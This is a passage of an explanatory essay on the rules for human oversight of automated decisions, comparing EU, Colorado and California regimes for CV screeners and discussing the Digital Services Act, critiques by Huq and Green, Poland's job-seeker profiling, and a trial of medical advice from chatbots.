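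A covered business must give notice before using the technology and, on request, explain how it produced its output. It must also either let people opt out and have the decision made another way, or offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. An opt-out lets people who distrust the software avoid it from the start. An appeal is cheaper for the business because only people unhappy with the result will use it.

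Under an exception for hiring, an employer does not have to offer either protection if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A tool that also predicted how long applicants would stay in the job might fall outside the exception. The exception replaces review of the individual case with evidence about the system as a whole, which could be worthwhile if the testing is sound. But a rejected applicant cannot easily check the testing, and even well-validated software will wrongly reject some suitable people.

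Legislators have treated discipline and dismissal separately. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 7, a wider bill on automated decisions at work, objecting that its notice duties would reach even innocuous tools, which is the argument for exempting low-stakes software. Senate Bill 947 is narrower. As introduced in 2026, it would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would require a person to look into the facts independently. Turning down an applicant is neither discipline nor dismissal, so those provisions would not cover the CV screener, which would remain under the privacy rules.

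### One CV screener under three regimes

Suppose software ranks 400 applicants for one post. A recruiter reads the top 40 applications and interviews ten people. The applicant ranked 250th receives a rejection, and nobody has opened her CV.

| | European Union | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Use in recruitment (AI Act); a solely automated decision (GDPR) | A score or ranking that materially influences the decision | No qualifying human involvement, at a business covered by the privacy law |
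| Notice beforehand | The employer tells applicants it uses the system | A prominent public notice is enough | Notice at or before collection of the applicant's data |
| After a rejection | An explanation on request | A disclosure within 30 days, without a request | Information on request about how the software reached its output |
| Human reconsideration | Available under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated and rested on contract or consent | On request, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |
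| Start | GDPR already applies; AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | 1 January 2027 |

All three regimes probably cover her case once their rules apply, but they would give her different protections. In Colorado the employer would notify her without her asking, and she could correct factual mistakes such as a wrong employment date, though not the score itself. She could then request a human review. In California she might get information but no appeal if the screener had been validated. In the EU the GDPR could give her human intervention, and the AI Act would add an explanation of the software's role.

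Colorado's review may still come too late for this job. Staney reports that the employer has 30 days to send the disclosure and, if the applicant requests a review, must finish it within 45 days without using AI. An applicant who asked on the day the disclosure arrived could wait up to 75 days from the rejection. The August draft would have suspended an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". Employers could hold a post open for 75 days, but few would want to.

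Suppose the recruiter reads all 400 applications carefully and takes notes before looking at the scores. The decision is then probably outside Article 22 and California's automated-decision rules, and in Colorado the employer has a good chance of rebutting the presumption. The AI Act would still apply, because the software's purpose has not changed. Where coverage depends on human involvement, the applicant can lose the notice and the right to object afterwards because a person reviewed her application carefully beforehand. That may be a fair exchange if the recruiter did the work, but the applicant can't know whether that happened without the notice that might have told her.

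### Adding a person to escape the rules

Carefully reading 400 applications at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, while clicking "approve" on all of them at five seconds each takes about 33 minutes. If a person's presence is enough to exempt a decision from the rules, the employer saves more than 32 hours by having that person only click "approve", and the applicants gain nothing from it.

Regulators have tried to close this route in different ways. Under the European guidelines on Article 22, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. California put similar conditions into its definition of human involvement. Colorado went further by making the employer prove that the review happened. That burden of proof matters because a rejected applicant cannot know how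 long a recruiter spent on her CV, whereas the employer can keep records.

Business groups object that Colorado's presumption treats genuine review the same as fake review. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued this in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was "consistent with the outcome" it suggested. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as accurate software would trigger the presumption, so the employer would gain little from the review. Crenshaw wanted the test to depend instead on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work.

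The criticism is right that agreement alone proves nothing, but the rules largely account for this because employers can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent work. The August draft offered two standards for rebuttal, and the law firm blog Byte Back (2026) judged the second easier for employers to meet. By October the department had chosen the second, which Crenshaw welcomed. The remaining burden is keeping evidence, since even an employer whose recruiters already read applications properly would have to record that they do.

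If disagreement counts as evidence of independence, an employer might encourage recruiters to overrule a few scores, including correct ones, just to have overrides on record. A log of what each recruiter read, and for how long, would be better evidence than the number of overrides.

### Objections about cost and timing

Business groups do not generally oppose a legal threshold, but they want it higher and clearer. In its comments on the Colorado rules (2026), the technology trade association CCIA complained that covering any more-than-minimal factor sets a much lower threshold than California's test of substantial replacement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, warned that the draft definitions could cover ordinary business activity and asked for objective indicators of influence. By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America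 and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

Crenshaw objected that the department had published no quantitative estimate of the cost. The complaint is fair, because the cost could vary widely. If 20 of the 390 applicants who did not get an interview asked for a review, and each review took an hour at an illustrative $50, the employer would pay $1,000, or $2.50 per application received. If half of them asked, it would pay $9,750. The employer would also have to pay for notices, record-keeping and tracing the sources of personal data. Crenshaw singled out the tracing, because the October draft required employers to name each source, including those their vendors used.

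The schedule was also tight. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May. The attorney general published draft rules in August and adopted the final version about six weeks before the law was to take effect. Crenshaw asked for either staged deadlines or at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties. At the October hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained about the schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

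The department kept the January date. According to Crenshaw, it replied that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw answered that such a statement binds nobody and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. Until 2030, however, the statute requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible, unless the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

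In an open letter of July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for the listed uses by sixteen months. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, which made the original date hard to defend. But the delay also means that rejected applicants must wait sixteen more months before they can rely on the Act's protections.

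Colorado's January date may have little effect at first. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in the US District Court for the District of Colorado, and the US government has joined the case on xAI's side. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Staney reported in early December that enforcement was still on hold. If the court has not ruled by January, an employer that sends no notices that month could permanently escape state penalties for those omissions.

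Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the act, though they can still bring discrimination claims under other laws. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

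## The case for protections owed whatever the stakes

A legal threshold leaves out everyone whose case falls below it. Someone whose post disappears from a website, or whose email a filter discards, may never learn that software was responsible. Supporters of a universal minimum think an organisation owes a few protections, usually notice, a reason and a way to object, to anyone its software makes a decision about, however small the matter. More expensive protections, such as human review, could still depend on the stakes.

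Legal scholars have worked out the last of these, the right to contest, in most detail. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose it for American law and model it on due process, the fair procedure a government owes people when it takes something from them. They want this individual right in addition to the regulation of whole systems, on which other American proposals had concentrated. They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and by whether it prescribes only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. "Answer every complaint within 30 days" would be a procedural rule, which an employer could obey without ever changing a decision. "Reverse any rejection based on a false record" would give the applicant a substantive right.

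Kaminski and Urban write about important decisions, such as university admissions and loans. To extend the right to cover trivial decisions, supporters need reasons that do not depend on how much a person stands to lose.

### Respect for the person

Objecting to a decision can matter to someone even if the decision doesn't change. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which concerns AI in courtrooms, distinguishes between letting people contest decisions to correct errors and doing so to respect their dignity. Some theories base that dignity on people's capacity to reason. On that view, an organisation should give someone reasons because they can assess and respond to them. Other theories base dignity on people's relationships with one another, so that hearing someone out shows that what they say matters.

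The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on informed self-advocacy, roughly the ability to speak up for oneself with enough understanding to do it well. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), she regards the ability to contest decisions as central to such self-advocacy.

If the purpose of giving reasons is to help people advocate for themselves, some explanations are much better than others. Researchers often favour counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the outcome. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where someone accepts that a decision was correct but wants a different one, from contestation, where they think it was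 wrong. The lender's explanation helps with recourse because it tells the applicant how much more she needs to earn. It gives her no ground for contesting the decision unless she can also see the income the lender had on file. If the file says $30,000 and she earns $36,000, she has a case. A plain list of the facts used may therefore be more useful for contesting a decision than a sophisticated account of the model.

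The argument from respect weakens as decisions become more trivial. People make small judgements about one another all day without giving reasons, and few of these are insults. The argument is more convincing when an organisation applies its rules to people who cannot easily go elsewhere. That could include a social network that suspends an account, but probably not a spam filter that its user chose and can switch off.

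### What the deployer cannot see

A decision may look trivial only because the organisation does not know what it means to the person affected. A message that a spam filter blocks could be a shop's newsletter or a notice of a hospital appointment. A platform that removes a video may not know whether the uploader was amusing friends or earning a living.

Suppose a platform wrongly removes a million posts. Nearly every removal costs the user the equivalent of about ten cents in annoyance, but a hundred of them cost $5,000 each. The ordinary removals add up to about $100,000 in harm and the hundred unusual ones to $500,000. A manager who looked at a typical removal would see nothing worth protecting, even though five-sixths of the harm comes from the unusual ones. The platform cannot identify those hundred users in advance, but they have the strongest reason to object, and they can do so if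 they know about the removal and objecting is easy.

This argument gives even people who don't care about being treated with respect a reason to support notice and a simple way to object. But it depends on the worst-affected people being able to complain, and some will be too ill, too busy or too unfamiliar with the language to do so.

### Complaints as a way of finding faults

Complaints also help people who never complain. If fifty users report that a filter is marking messages from the same hospital as junk, the provider can correct the fault for everyone.

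*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a "credible second look" at individual decisions and for the results to influence the rules. It suggests periodic reviews of recurring complaints and public statements on how appeals have changed policy. It also recommends guaranteeing reviewers access to information about the model where they need it, because someone who sees only one case may not be able to tell a local mistake from a general fault.

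Complaints are a skewed sample, however, because they come from people who noticed the decision and had time to object. A provider that retrained its software directly on them would tune it to the people who complain most. Complaints can reveal that a fault exists, but measuring how common it is takes a random sample.

### How the Digital Services Act handles complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 nearly puts the minimum into practice for users of online platforms. If a platform removes a baker's video for breaking its terms, Article 17 requires it to tell her no later than the day of the removal, provided it has her contact details. The notice must give the facts the platform relied on, the term she broke, any use of automation in the decision, and the ways to object. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account.

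Article 20 gives the baker at least six months to complain, online and free of charge. The platform should not expect her to cite legal provisions. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, so the platform cannot decide it by automation alone. If the complaint shows that the video broke no rule, the platform must reverse the removal without undue delay.

Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified body independent of the platform. The body charges her little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees, and if she loses, she does not have to cover the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The platform does not have to follow the decision, but it must publish the share of such decisions it carries out. She can also go to court at any stage.

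The baker has these rights whether the video had eight views or brought in most of her customers. Colorado's act does not cover content moderation. The result is lopsided even within the EU, since someone whose holiday video is removed can demand reconsideration, while the AI Act gives a rejected job applicant no such right. Legislators justified the platform rules partly by users' freedom of expression, so they did not regard removals as trivial.

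The rules also include exceptions. Small firms must give reasons but are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules. Platforms need not explain why they removed deceptive bulk advertising. If someone frequently sends manifestly unfounded complaints, platforms must, after a warning, stop handling that person's complaints for a reasonable period. Even a minimum that applies whatever the stakes may need exceptions to limit cost and abuse.

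Most arguments for having a complaints page require that users be able to find and understand it. The law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) reports that the European Commission treats robust appeals as a core obligation in its preliminary findings. Platforms that fall short risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

### A minimum with stricter controls on top

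The EDPS checklist of 2026 is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Its first section sets minimum controls for any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals. Institutions should document who is responsible, make decisions traceable to their grounds, offer an accessible way to appeal, and use people's feedback when they update the system. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary proceedings, the section adds independent checks by more than one person and a procedure for settling disagreements.

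The second section applies where operators have authority to intervene. They should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal and take breaks from high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and each shift should have a maximum workload. The checklist therefore adds controls either because a decision is serious or because the institution is relying on an operator to catch mistakes.

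The checklist falls short as a minimum for the people affected because no item covers telling them that software was involved. The plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning go to the staff who use it. Data protection law may separately require telling the people affected, but an institution could meet the checklist's item on accessible appeals while few people knew they had anything to appeal against.

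The EDPS also warns against using human oversight to compensate for a bad system. If software needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should deal with the risks before using it.

### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) begins with a case that seems to favour human review. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman applying for federal housing assistance, and she was cleared only after a conscientious official looked into the result. Huq accepts that her case is troubling but denies that it justifies a general right to a human decision.

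Huq doubts that a human decision is more respectful than a machine's. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her, whereas a machine is at least impersonal. A human decision does not always come with a better explanation either, because people's reasoning can be as opaque as software's.

Human review may also add errors. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. Restricting review to people who appeal does not solve the problem, because some people will appeal correct decisions and win. Huq expects wealth, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

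The effect is easy to reproduce with invented figures. Suppose software turns down 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of the 100 appeal, and so do 200 of the 900 whom it turned down correctly. If reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the correct ones, they fix 40 errors and create 40 new ones. Appeals reduce the number of errors only when

*a* × *W* > *b* × *R*

where *W* and *R* are the numbers of wrong and right decisions that people appeal, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each that reviewers reverse.

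New errors also harm people, since housing assistance given to an ineligible applicant is not available to an eligible one. Huq adds that the law often fixes which facts count, and when it does, other facts an applicant raises cannot change the answer. If the software ignores something important, correcting one case at a time may delay a repair that would help everyone.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Under this right, the tool should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, in ways that Huq leaves for later work. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a calibrated model's probabilities match how often things happen. In a shorter essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq proposes enforcing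 the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman.

Huq assumes throughout that something material is at stake. If individual human review is hard to justify in housing decisions, it must be even harder to justify for a deleted post.

### Replies to Huq

Huq objects to the right to a human decision, which leaves much of the minimum protection in place. An organisation can give notice and reasons without a human decision, and it can answer some objections by correcting a record and running the software again. Taylor's complaint was of this kind, because she needed the facts on her file corrected. A rule that specifies which facts count does not help someone whose file has those facts wrong.

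Improving the system also does nothing for the people it has already harmed. The essay in Psyche describes MiDAS, software that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, about 85% of them (roughly 34,000) falsely. An audit could have shown that the software was broken, but each wrongly penalised claimant would still have needed the accusation withdrawn. Where people worked with the software, about 44% of the flags were false. Huq calls that little better than a coin toss, though it is about half the rate for the software alone.

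Huq replies that a mistake is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts accept that they will sometimes convict innocent people. But those courts also hear appeals. A society can tolerate some errors and still owe something to a person who can show that their case was decided wrongly.

A more principled reply is to reject the calculation altogether. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights on the basis of a utilitarian projection that they would be better off. This argument is strong where housing or liberty is at stake, but it is a weak defence of a universal minimum, because few people would consider an explanation of why an email was sent to junk a basic right.

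The objection that people use appeals unequally is harder to answer. Free complaints that need no legal language, as in the Digital Services Act, reduce the advantage of wealth and education without removing it. Huq concedes that individual review might help to diagnose systemic problems, and an organisation can do more by treating a successful complaint as a reason to search for similar cases. If one applicant shows that the software confused her with someone of the same name, the organisation can check every other applicant whose record might contain the same mistake, including those who never appealed.

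### What a spam filter would owe

A minimum designed for housing decisions would be absurd for email filtering. A separate notice for each junked message would fill the inbox with the clutter the filter was meant to remove. Human review would be worse. If a provider had 100 million users and each rescued one message a month from the junk folder, reviewing every rescue for 30 seconds would take about 833,000 hours a month, the work of more than 5,500 full-time staff.

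The junk folder and its "not spam" button give users nearly the same protection with almost no extra work. The folder shows users which messages were filtered, a one-line label can give the reason, and pressing the button is an objection that always succeeds. Huq's worry about undeserving appeals mostly doesn't apply here either, because a user who rescues real junk bears most of the consequences.

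For the recipient, an undo button can satisfy the minimum and can be better than an appeal, as long as the message can still be recovered. If the provider deletes junk after a week, a user returning from a two-week holiday may find the message already gone. A filter that blocks messages before they reach the junk folder gives the recipient no notice and no way to undo the decision.

The sender has no button for correcting the filter's mistake either. A plumber whose invoices go to junk may conclude that customers are refusing to pay. The Digital Services Act's complaint and dispute rules do not apply, because ordinary email falls outside its definition of an online platform. The provider could tell senders when it blocks their mail and let them ask for a check of their address, which would cost far less than examining each message. It would have to keep the reasons fairly general, since spammers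 could also use a detailed explanation to get through.

Undo works because the affected person controls it and using it takes little from anyone else. In hiring, the recruiter has that control, and giving one applicant an interview may mean denying another, so an applicant needs a reason for the decision and someone to answer an objection. In an emergency department, a formal appeal would come too late, but a sign telling waiting patients to alert a nurse if they feel worse lets them object while it can still help. The sign costs almost nothing, but the nurse who has to respond costs more.

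## The case against answering higher stakes with more human review

People who favour scaled principles, a legal threshold or a universal minimum mostly agree that a person should examine the gravest cases. Sceptics doubt that a person can do this effectively. The cost rule for safeguards already implies that a reviewer who catches no errors has no value, however high the stakes. Sceptics think such a reviewer can even do harm, because organisations that trust their reviewers may accept worse software.

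Suppose a hospital will accept mistakes in 1% of its triage ratings. It expects nurses to catch half the software's mistakes, so it buys software that is wrong 2% of the time. If busy nurses catch only one mistake in twenty, 1.9% of the final ratings are wrong. Had the hospital expected nurses to catch none, it would have required software with a 1% error rate, and its patients would have suffered about half as many mistakes.

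### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that governments have made this mistake on a large scale. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires agencies to test, before adopting software, whether their staff can oversee it.

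Green concludes from experiments on reviewers that they usually cannot tell when the software is wrong, and that they often override it when it is right. The task may be unreasonable. An agency typically buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Yet a reviewer who is less accurate overall can still catch particular mistakes by using information the software lacks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one should distrust the estimate. Green answers that an agency should build any missing consideration into the software or stop using it. That works for common circumstances, but no developer can list every unusual one in advance.

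Reviewers can also greatly reduce the errors of very bad software. Michigan's MiDAS system made false accusations of fraud about half as often when people were involved. A sceptic would reply that nearly half of those accusations were still false, and that having reviewers makes such a process easier to defend.

Green's example of that kind of defence is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score from software called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court relied on the judge's discretion and so avoided the harder question of whether the software was good enough to influence anyone's sentence.

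### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, the companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a tool might still produce useful leads if detectives checked every one, but nearly all the protection would then come from the checking. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to rely on that checking.

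The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", because the human nearest the technology takes the blame and protects it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact and protects the driver. Crootof and colleagues describe another case, the 2017 collision between the American destroyer *John S. McCain* and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the new navigation system showed this in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system has faced any known consequences.

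### Poland's job-seeker profiles

In 2014 Poland introduced software at almost 350 job centres that sorted unemployed people into three groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports that the software scored 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview. Advisers asked people about their main obstacle to finding work and had to match each answer to one of 22 options. The software put about two-thirds of people in the second group, which received most of the help, and around 30% in the third. The third group was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little.

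The software only recommended a profile, and the adviser could change it. Early statistics showed that advisers did so in just under 1% of cases. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports a later figure of below 4%. Both figures may understate the advisers' influence, because some entered answers with the resulting profile in mind, which left no override on record.

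Advisers had reasons besides satisfaction to accept the software's recommendations. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that advisers lacked time to consider each case and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Advisers also had to justify overriding a recommendation, but not accepting one.

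Even a diligent adviser could not have discovered one of the system's main faults by reviewing cases. The labour ministry's internal documents show that officials tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the other two, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A person's profile therefore depended partly on a quota that was not visible in their file.

Job seekers had no way to challenge their profile either. In theory, profiling required their consent, but Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that anyone who refused lost their unemployed status.

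Outside institutions did better. The campaign group Panoptykon went to court for details of the system and published the scoring rules. The national audit office found that profiling was ineffective and could discriminate, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019. But this took about five years, and the court objected to how the government had authorised the use of personal data, not to the unfairness of the profiles.

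### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The Polish advisers had the authority to override the software but lacked much of what they needed to use that authority well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four conditions that the EDPS later adopted. Overseers need *causal power*, meaning they can do something that would avert the harm. They need *epistemic access*, or enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose the right action. They need *self-control*, which includes being able to pay attention and carry out what they decide. They also need *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

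Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, blaming a reviewer who had no real power or knowledge is mistaken as well as unkind. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, if they had not had a meaningful choice.

A recruiter reviewing a CV screener's rejections can have causal power if the employer lets her reinstate an applicant. But if the employer has already filled the interview slots, her override button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to make a difference. She also needs a way to report patterns. If the screener marks applicants down for career breaks, she can reinstate those whose files she reads, but only the vendor or the employer can change the scoring.

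Epistemic access is much harder, because nobody knows the right answer. If 400 people apply for a post and the employer hires one, it learns how that person performs but never how the other 399 would have done. A recruiter who disagrees with a low score has only her own opinion to weigh against it and won't find out later which was right, whereas a triage nurse may at least see a patient get worse.

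Some of the screener's mistakes can be checked objectively. It might misread a date, or give different scores to two CVs that are identical except for the applicant's age. An employer could plant such mistakes to see whether recruiters notice. Airports do something similar when they insert fictional threats into X-ray images to keep staff alert, and the EDPS recommends their method as a model. This would test whether recruiters catch such errors, but not whether they can recognise a suitable applicant. For tasks without an objective answer, the EDPS wants reviewers to have criteria for a good decision. Criteria can make recruiters' decisions more consistent, but those decisions could still be wrong.

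Self-control may fail because the work is dull. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A recruiter reading her three-hundredth CV is in much the same position. Shorter shifts and more varied work would help, but they would cost more.

A reviewer's intentions may also conflict with her role. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfairness while inviting only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. An employer could give the duties to different people, but both would still work for the employer. Targets can also undermine review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments, managers put the volume of debt notices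 ahead of accuracy, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed notices without proper review.

Making reviewers answer for their decisions could strengthen or weaken their motivation. Reviewers who must explain every override may accept a bad output to avoid the paperwork, and the Polish rule gave advisers that incentive. Requiring the same short explanation for agreeing as for disagreeing would remove it.

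An employer willing to spend money can largely give recruiters causal power and self-control, and can improve their intentions. It cannot tell them how rejected applicants would have performed. A wrong rejection matters more when the post is senior, but the recruiter is no better able to recognise one.

### Proof before use

Sceptics do not conclude that software should decide alone. Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes system before using it. Green would rule out some uses altogether, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the software is. Software may decide most cases if it is trustworthy and little judgement is needed. If the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should decide without it. In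 between, people decide by default, and the agency may add software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to show that the people and the software work well together. It would test the combination in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council agrees.

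In this scheme, higher stakes raise the standard of proof instead of the number of reviewers. Meeting that standard can take many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that review cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, a conventional trial needs about 2,300 cases with review and 2,300 without. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, it needs about 23,500 of each. Grave errors are often rare, so the evidence may be hardest to get for the systems where it matters most.

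In hiring, the trial would also face the same problem as recruiters, who can't count wrong rejections without knowing which ones were wrong. A strict version of Green's rule, applied to employers, might therefore exclude most CV screeners. Recruiters would go back to reading CVs unaided, though nobody has proved that they choose well either. A sceptic can defend requiring more proof of software than of recruiters, because a fault in shared software can affect thousands of applicants at once, while one recruiter's prejudices affect fewer people. That is a good reason to demand more evidence from a vendor serving thousands of employers than from a small firm with its own tool.

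Monitoring results across many cases avoids part of the problem. If a screener passes 20% of applicants under forty and 8% of those over forty, the employer has reason to investigate, although the gap might have an innocent explanation and cannot show which applicants deserved an interview. Reviewing a sample of individual decisions can add detail. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where risk is high or the software's confidence is low, but cautions that sampling happens after the decision and does not help people whose cases are not sampled.

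Overseers also need checking. The EDPS describes Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would limit or rotate overseers' terms, have several people share decisions, publish tests of whether the oversight works, and remain open to challenge in court. Lessons from the Polish case published by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, raise the possibility of prior approval by independent bodies that can assess human rights risks. More layers would have made Poland's quotas harder to hide, but each layer adds expense and delay, and the outer layers are too slow to help a particular patient or applicant.

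### What people do besides catch errors

Crootof and colleagues share much of this scepticism. They criticise lawmakers for adding a person to make up for software's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. But they also argue that nobody can judge whether the person is succeeding without knowing the person's role, and catching errors is only one possibility. They list nine kinds of role, some of which a reviewer could perform without ever improving accuracy.

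| Purpose | Example | Can it work if the reviewer catches no errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling emergencies | A nurse takes over triage when the software fails | Yes, if the nurse is still in practice |
| Giving reasons | A recruiter explains a rejection | Yes, if the recruiter knows the real reason |
| Dignity | An official listens to a benefit claimant | Partly, if the official really listens |
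| Accountability | A doctor answers for a treatment | Only if the doctor could have chosen differently |
| Slowing things down | A person approves each high-speed trade | Yes |
| Protecting jobs | An employer keeps staff it could replace | Yes |

The dignity argument for human review has two versions. In the stronger one, leaving a grave decision to software treats a person as an object, and a human presence is valuable in itself. In the weaker one, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human matters because they can consider individual circumstances or let the person object. A recruiter's five seconds of attention would hardly satisfy either version. A recruiter who listens to a rejected applicant and explains the decision might satisfy both, even if the rejection stands.

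The need for accountability is a weaker reply to the sceptics. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can legitimately answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A reviewer needs much the same things to catch errors, so one who lacks them is likely to become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. An employer could instead make a named executive answer for the decision to use the screener.

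The best reason to keep people even where software is more accurate is that they can take over in an emergency. If triage software goes down on a busy night, the hospital needs nurses who can rate patients themselves. Those nurses do not have to approve every rating on ordinary nights, but they do need practice, because skills can fade when software does the work. Having nurses rate some patients before seeing the software's answer would keep them in practice and give the hospital two independent ratings to compare.

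## Whether the stakes can be known before the decision

Impact scores, statutory lists and the sceptics' demand for proof before use all require someone to judge the stakes before the software decides anything. A developer can misjudge the stakes because people find new uses for its product, or because errors that look trivial individually add up. The stakes for a particular user may also differ from those for the typical user.

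### Medical advice from general chatbots

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those who had, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. These people are triaging themselves, even if they are using a general chat assistant that its developer did not intend for that purpose.

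An Oxford-led trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, examined how well this works. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources, such as a search engine. Each participant received one or two of ten invented cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

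When the researchers gave the models the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but named a relevant condition less often.

Conversation was the weak point. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was told to seek emergency care.

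The team collected its data in 2024, and today's models are far stronger, so these percentages are probably out of date. The trial also found that exam questions and conversations with simulated patients did little to predict how real people would fare, and that finding may hold for longer. A developer could therefore test a model carefully before release and still not know how often it would mislead the public.

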